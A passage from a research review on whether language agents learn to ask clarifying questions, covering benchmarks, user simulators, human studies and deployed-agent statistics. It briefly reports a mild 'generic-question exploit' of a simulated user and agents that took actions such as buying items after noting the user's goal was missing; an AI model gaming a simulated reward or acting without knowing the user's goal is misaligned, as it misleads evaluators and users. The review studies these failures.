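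*PersonaCUABench* provides a rougher check on whether agents know what is missing. Of the 609 questions its off-the-shelf agents asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were about neither. Not all of the 53% were mistakes. On tasks that change something, agents asked in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first, mostly to confirm the action, and in 16% of cases where the user told them to go ahead. Responding to these preferences is sensible but has little to do with detecting missing information, and the ask rate alone makes the two hard to tell apart.

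### Look-alike facts

Ask2Decide, a set of planning tasks by Tang and colleagues, includes the strictest test of whether agents ask about what matters. Many of the relevant facts are paired with a similar fact that concerns another object and doesn't affect the best plan. In the task with two vehicles, for example, the relevant deadline for vehicle 1 is paired with an irrelevant one for vehicle 2. An agent has to work out which routes each vehicle would drive to tell which deadline matters, because the wording doesn't reveal it.

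For off-the-shelf agents, the table shows how many of the relevant facts and twins they had learned from the simulated user before submitting a first plan. The large tasks are the 17 in the second-largest group.

| Model | Relevant facts | Twins | Relevant facts, large tasks | Twins, large tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% | 41% | 37% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 38% | 26% | 27% |
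| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39% | 32% | 31% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 3% | 0% | not reported | not reported |

The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the relevant facts and 32–41% of their irrelevant twins. These figures include facts that the simulated user volunteered. Counting only facts the models asked about, they learned 36–39% of the relevant facts and 27–31% of the twins. The models may therefore prefer relevant facts, but any preference is small. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the margins of error overlap, at 42–63% for relevant facts and 30–53% for twins.

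On the large tasks, the preference disappears. GPT-6.1 Sol asked the most questions there, 11.2 per task, yet learned a slightly larger share of the twins than of the relevant facts. Its questions may have been reasonable for somebody who knows what usually goes wrong in scheduling, but it didn't base them on the plan it was making. Over all 43 tasks, the four models' first plans were impossible to carry out 58–98% of the time, compared with 5–28% when the models had every fact from the start.

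These results suggest an ability somewhere between detecting missing information and reacting to trivial cues such as prompt length. The agent seems to recognise the kind of fact that is often missing, but not to check whether this particular one matters. This would look like detection in most of the training environments described so far, because few or none of their missing facts are irrelevant. In HiL-Bench, for example, an irrelevant question gets no information and loses 0.1, but nothing in the task is designed to prompt one. A builder who wants agents to reason about relevance would have to add twins to the training set and penalise asking about them.

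### Acting when there is no readable task

An agent that bases its decisions on what it needs to know should stop if it can't read the task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* tested this by replacing the task description with "xxxx" in the middle of an attempt. The rest of the record stayed the same, including the earlier actions, the current observation and the available next steps. The instructions told the model to think first and explicitly allowed it to ask the user a question. The test used 400 such situations from a simulated household (ALFWorld), a set of science experiments (ScienceWorld) and an online shop (WebShop), and each model responded ten times to each situation. The table shows how often off-the-shelf models simply took the next action.

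| Model | Household | Science | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

The models' behavior depended on whether the situation suggested an obvious next step. If a household agent has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe. In situations like this, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. So it can ask when the goal is missing, but it does so mainly when it also doesn't know how to continue.

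Some models acted even after noting in their reasoning that information was missing. DeepSeek acknowledged the missing requirements before 920 of its 960 actions in the shop. Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the user's goal wasn't stated, argued that its own earlier choice of grey curtains must have had a reason, and bought them. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned the missing task before only 1.4% of its shop actions, but it also produced far less visible reasoning, so its rate can't be compared with DeepSeek's.

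Part of this behaviour has a reasonable explanation. A record of sensible earlier steps is evidence about what the user wanted, and an agent that opens the safe loses little if it is wrong. Buying the curtains is harder to justify. In any case, the missing information here is about as obvious as it could be, so the agent's failure to ask can't be explained by the gap being hard to notice.

### How ordinary training affects this

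The same study tracked seven open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, as they learned to imitate recorded attempts at complete tasks. None was learning to ask questions. Over 800 training steps, the models' average attention to each word of the task description fell, and their attention to the current observation rose. Attention is how a language model weighs earlier text when producing the next word. It is only indirect evidence of what the model relies on, since later words can also carry information about the task.

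A behavioural test supports this. The researchers replaced the task in a recorded situation with one for which the recorded next action was wrong. As training went on, the models repeated that action more often in most settings. Making the model restate the task first didn't solve the problem. One trained Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in the drawer. A smaller check with reinforcement learning, run only on Qwen3-4B, also showed less attention to the task and more repetition of unsuitable actions.

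This likely happens because a model trained on complete, successful attempts rarely has to read the task to predict the next action. If the recorded agent has selected every option on a product page, the next action is nearly always to buy, and the model can predict that from the page alone. Training sets for asking questions can have the same weakness. If an unusual phrase in the prompt always predicts a question, the model can learn when to ask without comparing the request with the files.

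The remedy in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* is to compare two tasks in the same situation. Let ρ be the cost of predicting the recorded response under a replacement task, divided by its cost under the original task. Here cost means the average negative log-probability per token. A high ρ means that the response depends on which task the model has read. Training adds a penalty when this ratio falls below its starting value, ρ₀:

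penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

If the ratio starts at 1.5 and falls to 1.2, the penalty is 0.3 × log(1.5/1.2), or about 0.07. If it stays at 1.5 or rises, there is no penalty. With this penalty, Qwen3-8B's average success on new kinds of tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%, and the model repeated unsuitable actions less often.

On the science tasks, training with a replacement task improved success only when the replacement resembled the original task. Success was 25.4% with ordinary training, 32.3% with a similar replacement, and 24.7% with a random one. A random replacement is probably too easy to tell apart from the original, so the model learns nothing from the contrast. The same reasoning favours training agents to ask questions using nearly identical complete and incomplete versions of a task, because the agent then has to find the one difference that matters. Nobody seems to have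 tested this directly by training one agent on such pairs and another on unrelated complete and incomplete tasks.

### What trained agents have shown so far

CIGAsk, the method by Li and colleagues, also transferred to new material. After training on financial questions, the model asked for clarification on only 9.4% of 500 general-knowledge questions from NQ Open. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is selective, and note that it asked about unclear words and time periods rather than making generic requests for context.

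The low rate could equally mean that the model had only learned to notice something like a missing year in a table with two columns of figures. AmbigNQ's questions come from NQ Open, and Li and colleagues list 79% of AmbigNQ as ambiguous. If the share in their 500 questions is similar, the model asked about at most 12% of the ambiguous ones (9.4/79), compared with 87.3% in finance. But many ambiguities in general-knowledge questions only become apparent when somebody looks up the answer, and the model had no documents to search, so it may not have been able to detect them. To distinguish these explanations, Li and colleagues would need to report separate ask rates for the ambiguous and the clear questions in that sample.

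Other training experiments include parts of the tests described above, usually because of how their builders made the data. UserVille's agent asked questions mainly when it received the vague version of a software request, but it could have recognized those versions by their length. CLARITI was trained on issues rewritten by DeepSeek-V3 and tested on issues rewritten by GPT-5. Its questions still helped a coding agent fix more issues, so it can't have depended entirely on patterns in DeepSeek-V3's rewriting. This result is evidence about which questions to ask but not about when to ask, because CLARITI had no complete issues, where no question was needed.

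These experiments make it unlikely that trained agents only memorise phrases from a single domain or a single rewriting model. But no training study appears to have reported the tests that would distinguish detecting missing information from reacting to broader cues: look-alike facts, a comparison with a text classifier, or vague prompts whose answer is in a file. Results from off-the-shelf models give some reason to expect that a trained agent would do worse on these tests than on its builder's own test set.

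The four-version test would be a good place to start because it needs little compute compared with training. Running 100 tasks in all four versions would take 400 rollouts and measure the effect of missing information and the effect of the cue to within about 10 percentage points each. The builder could repeat the test for length, formal wording and the presence of the question tool. The next training set could then include complete tasks that contain whichever cue had the largest effect.

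## Does the training carry over to real users?

A simulated user has a complete request and a rule for answering questions about it. Real users often have neither. A person asked which team should get a report may say "the usual people", name one team and forget another, or not know. The same person may decide an hour later that only the summary should go out, or get tired of questions and tell the agent to proceed.

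Training could carry over to some new situations and not to others. After training, an agent may face:

- a new simulated user, which words or withholds its answers differently
- a new domain, such as software after training on databases
- a naturally incomplete request, which a person wrote and no builder edited
- a real person, who answers the questions

Researchers have tested new simulated users far more often than real people.

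### A test with 76 people

Pranav and colleagues ran the most direct test, a study whose plan they registered before collecting data. They compared Qwen3-8B before and after training on image requests with details removed. Each participant saw a photo, wrote a prompt for it and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, stopping when they chose. The assistant then wrote a final description, and an image generator made one image from it. Each person completed six rounds, three with each version in random order, for a total of 456. The researchers paid participants $12 an hour and promised a bonus for close matches in the instructions.

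The researchers measured fidelity by calculating the cosine similarity of each image and text to the photo or to a detailed description of it. The score is how much that similarity rose from the person's first prompt to the assistant's final description.

| Average per round | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in similarity, image to photo | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Rise in similarity, text to description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
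| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Tokens the assistant generated | 5,563 | 2,698 |

Training roughly doubled the benefit of the conversation, while people answered 43% fewer questions and finished 18% sooner. The trained assistant used about half as much compute, mainly because it did less hidden reasoning. But people read and wrote more words in total, because the questions and answers were longer. The study didn't establish whether the rounds felt like less effort.

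The improvement is much smaller with real users than with simulated ones. Training added about 0.053 to the rise in image similarity and 0.171 to the rise in text similarity with simulated users, but only 0.0075 and 0.017 with people. Participants wrote their first prompts while looking at the photo, and the median length was 74 words, so these prompts probably left out less than the training requests did.

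Pranav and colleagues emphasise larger effects of 0.014 for images and 0.034 for text, which they get by comparing rounds with the same number of answers. That adjustment is questionable because the assistant's questions influence when people stop. The unadjusted effects are the safer figures and are still statistically significant. The researchers also lowered the preregistered time threshold for excluding participants from 30 to 25 minutes, which affected three people.

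Before training, the assistant often asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the castles in a picture were part of a flag's design. After training, it asked more open questions, such as what the background should include. People hedged less when answering the open questions, with fewer replies like "I think maybe gothic revival".

The trained assistant probably picked up this habit from the simulated user. In an audit of their conversations, 81% of the hidden details the simulated user revealed came in reply to questions that named only a general topic, and 31% of its answers revealed two or more details. This is a mild form of the generic-question exploit described earlier, but it seems to have helped with people too, since they answered broad questions with fuller descriptions.

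The task was easier than most real delegation in one respect, because participants could look at the photo throughout, so they usually knew the answer and had no reason to change their minds. The assistant also asked a question on every turn until the person stopped it, so the study tests whether training improves what an agent asks, but not whether the agent asks at the right time.

### Better questions or better guesses?

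Training might also have taught the assistant to guess what photos usually contain. In simulation, Pranav and colleagues ruled this out by switching off the questions, which removed the trained assistant's advantage. The human study had no condition without questions, so they looked at how the advantage varied with the number of questions people answered.

With three to five answers, the trained assistant did significantly better on all four measures of similarity. With four answers, its advantage in image similarity was 0.023. With no answers or one, none of the differences was significant. This is the expected pattern if the benefit comes from the questions.

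This evidence is weaker than the simulated control, though. Someone who stops immediately may have written an unusually complete prompt, which leaves either assistant little to add. Each number of answers also had few rounds, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

### Training with impatient users

Pranav and colleagues trained another version of the assistant with a simulated user that could stop answering at any point. If the assistant can ask up to B questions, the chance that the user answers at most b of them is:

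P(patience ≤ b) = (b/B)^1.5

If the assistant asks ten questions, the user has a 35% chance of stopping by the fifth and a 15% chance of answering all ten. The researchers expected this to teach the assistant to ask the most valuable questions first.

Training with impatient simulated users gave no clear benefit. When tested with impatient users, the assistant trained this way recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the one trained with patient users. The more noticeable effect was that it stopped asking earlier. When the assistants could decide how many questions to ask a patient user, the one trained for impatience asked 4.8 fewer questions than there were missing details, while the other asked 1.9 fewer. Stopping early reduced the share of details recovered by 7 to 13 percentage points, depending on the assistant and the user.

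A likely reason is that neither assistant had practised deciding when to stop asking questions. During training, the program set the number of questions, and the questioning ended early only if the user lost patience. A builder who wants an agent to stop at the right time has to let it make that decision in training.

Real users' patience also differed from the formula, in which patience depends only on the number of questions. People answered fewer questions from the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already told it what mattered. Pranav and colleagues suggest a simulated user whose patience depends on how much important information it still has to share.

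### What people say after a wrong plan

Tang and colleagues looked more closely at how people answer. They had 19 people play the operator, the person who knows what has changed that day, in 79 sessions covering 22 of the Ask2Decide planning tasks. The agent was an off-the-shelf DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The participants weren't experts in scheduling or logistics, so they had notes with the hidden facts, and the app could show them whether a proposed plan would work.

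The researchers ran the same tasks with an uncalibrated simulated operator, a language model given the notes and a prompt explaining the rules. They then used the human sessions to build a calibrated operator, CalOp.

| | People | Uncalibrated simulator | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Hidden facts per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that omit the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
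| Average loss of the final plan (0 is best) | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

The third row matters most for training because it affects whether an agent should guess first and wait for a correction. Suppose a guess is right 25% of the time, a wrong guess does no harm, and the agent's second attempt succeeds only if the user supplies the missing fact. Guessing first then succeeds in 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.93 = 95% of cases with the uncalibrated simulator, but in 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.57 = 68% with people. Asking first earns 0.9 if it guarantees success and has a penalty of 0.1. An agent trained with the uncalibrated simulator would therefore learn to guess first, even though asking first earns more with people.

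The uncalibrated simulator was less helpful than people at first, but more helpful once something had gone wrong. The agent's first plan was unworkable in 48.5% of its sessions with the simulator and 32.9% of those with people. After revisions, the figures were 6.1% and 7.6%.

CalOp produces each reply in three steps:

1. A program chooses how to behave, for example whether to reject the plan, hint at the problem or correct it, and how long the reply should be. It uses the rates at which nine of the participants did these things.
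2. A language model picks the hidden facts that the agent's message asks about.
3. The same model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

Over eleven measures of reply style and content, CalOp's average distance from people was 0.213, compared with 0.395 for the uncalibrated simulator. This comparison overstates how well CalOp would match new people, because it includes the nine participants whose behaviour set the rates, and because Tang and colleagues had already tried several other versions. CalOp withholds facts 48% of the time, which is close to the human rate largely by design.

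A more independent test is whether agents produce similar plans with CalOp and with people. The average losses are close, but the margins of error are so wide that the uncalibrated simulator passes too. CalOp also gave wrong or invented answers 1.1% of the time. Tang and colleagues used it only to evaluate off-the-shelf agents, so we don't know whether training with it would produce better questions.

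### Does the choice of simulated user matter?

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) varied only the simulated user during training, then tested the trained assistants with people. The 3-billion-parameter assistants helped 283 participants with writing tasks such as blog posts and personal statements. They were rewarded for general helpfulness, so the study isn't specifically about clarifying questions.

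One assistant trained with a language model that was told to role-play a user. People preferred it to the untrained assistant in 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. Another assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on messages from real users. People preferred that one to the untrained assistant in 58% of comparisons, and to the assistant trained with role-play in 57%.

The two trained assistants scored almost the same when tested with the role-playing simulator, at 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. When tested with the simulator based on human messages, the assistant trained with role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. A high score with the training simulator is therefore poor evidence of how well an assistant will perform with real people. Using a larger model to role-play the user brought no significant improvement.

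Pranav et al.'s simulated user was a role-playing language model too, but the training still helped with real people. The task may explain the difference. A language model with a full description of a photo can report that a car is red about as well as a person can, but it is probably worse at imitating how someone reacts to a draft of a personal essay. In Suh and colleagues' automated tests, the advantage of the human-based simulator was largest in creative writing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics and coding.

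In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested trained agents with more simulators but not with people. MIMESIS is a simulated user trained on human conversations, some with people's own notes on why they sent each message. It was also trained in 13 difficult behaviours, such as withholding a requirement, gradually changing the goal and not cooperating when asked for clarification.

The researchers trained one agent with MIMESIS as the user and another with GPT-5.5, both in the environments from UserRL. They then tested both agents with nine simulators that neither had encountered in training. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the other, and scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with every simulator. In UserRL's own results, agents trained with Qwen3-32B as the user did well with GPT-4o. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that training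 can carry over to a new simulated user.

It is less clear what that implies about real users. Phan and colleagues report that an off-the-shelf GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of τ-Bench's customer-service tasks with real users. It completed 82–84% when three leading commercial models played the user, and about 48% when two small Qwen models did. With purpose-built simulators, its completion rate was within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real users. A test with an ordinary simulated user can therefore overstate an agent's success with people by about 20 percentage points, even if the agent has never trained with that simulator.

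### New domains

Qian and colleagues also tested whether the skill carries over to new kinds of task by keeping three of UserRL's eight environments out of training. The most relevant is IntentGym, where the agent has to find out what a vague request means. Training with the best reward raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.14 to 0.51 on travel tasks, which were part of its training, but only from 1.74 to 1.81 on IntentGym. Three versions trained with other rewards scored slightly or clearly below the untrained model on IntentGym.

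Learning to ask about travel preferences did little to help the model question vague requests in general. HiL-Bench's training carried over better between databases and software, but its tasks in both domains have the same kinds of blockers. Phan and colleagues test on UserRL's three held-out environments, but they average the results with those from the training environments. The evidence that training transfers to a new domain is weak unless the new tasks are structured much like the old ones.

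Qian and colleagues also replaced the simulated user with five computer science PhD students in two of the guessing games. In TelepathyGym, a game with 41 test tasks that was not used in training, the trained 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 61% with GPT-4o as the user to 78% with the students. The 8-billion-parameter model's rose from 56% to 78%.

The students were only supposed to judge the model's questions and guesses, but some gave hints, such as saying that an event was in the past "but not that far". The comparison therefore suggests that people can be more helpful than a simulator that answers yes, no or maybe. It can't establish how much the training helped, because the untrained models never played with the students.

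### How often deployed agents ask

Most of the public field data comes from Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code, its programming agent. The relevant chart covers 500,000 interactive sessions, according to the caption MarketNews reproduced. Cosmic reports that on the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Experienced users tend to let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. They therefore depend more on the agent to ask before it makes a mistake.

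Many of the questions had little to do with missing facts. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather diagnostic information (21%) or clarify a vague request (13%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32%). If these shares also hold for the most complex goals, Claude asked about a vague request in about 2% of turns, and people volunteered missing context in about 2%. Claude probably should have asked for some of that context.

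Darwin AI also writes that Anthropic trains Claude to ask when it is uncertain. The field data can't show how much that training contributes, because the model, the harness and the instructions all affect how often Claude asks. Anthropic's published system prompt says that in ordinary conversation Claude tries to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification, and avoids asking more than one question per reply. A model that had learned to ask readily could therefore seem reluctant to ask in the chat app.

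Raising concerns about a request's purpose is a related skill, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model tends to do this earlier in a conversation than previous models did. The tests used potentially harmful requests, where the model has to decide whether to help at all, so the result is not evidence that it notices a missing file name or deadline.

Deployed agents receive naturally incomplete requests, but the published figures count questions per turn, not per incomplete request, so they don't provide an ask rate or a false-ask rate as defined for training. Pranav et al.'s participants also wrote their own incomplete requests, and the trained assistant asked better questions about them, but it could not choose whether to ask. So there is some evidence that training improves the questions an agent asks about natural requests, but almost none that it helps the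 agent recognise which requests need a question.

A laboratory could test whether the training carries over by using its own logs. Reviewers would label 200 requests that needed a question and 200 that didn't, and the laboratory would run the model on all of them before and after training. This would measure how often the model asks a question in each group, to within about 7 percentage points. People would need to answer the model's questions, because a simulated user would have to invent whatever the original user never wrote down.
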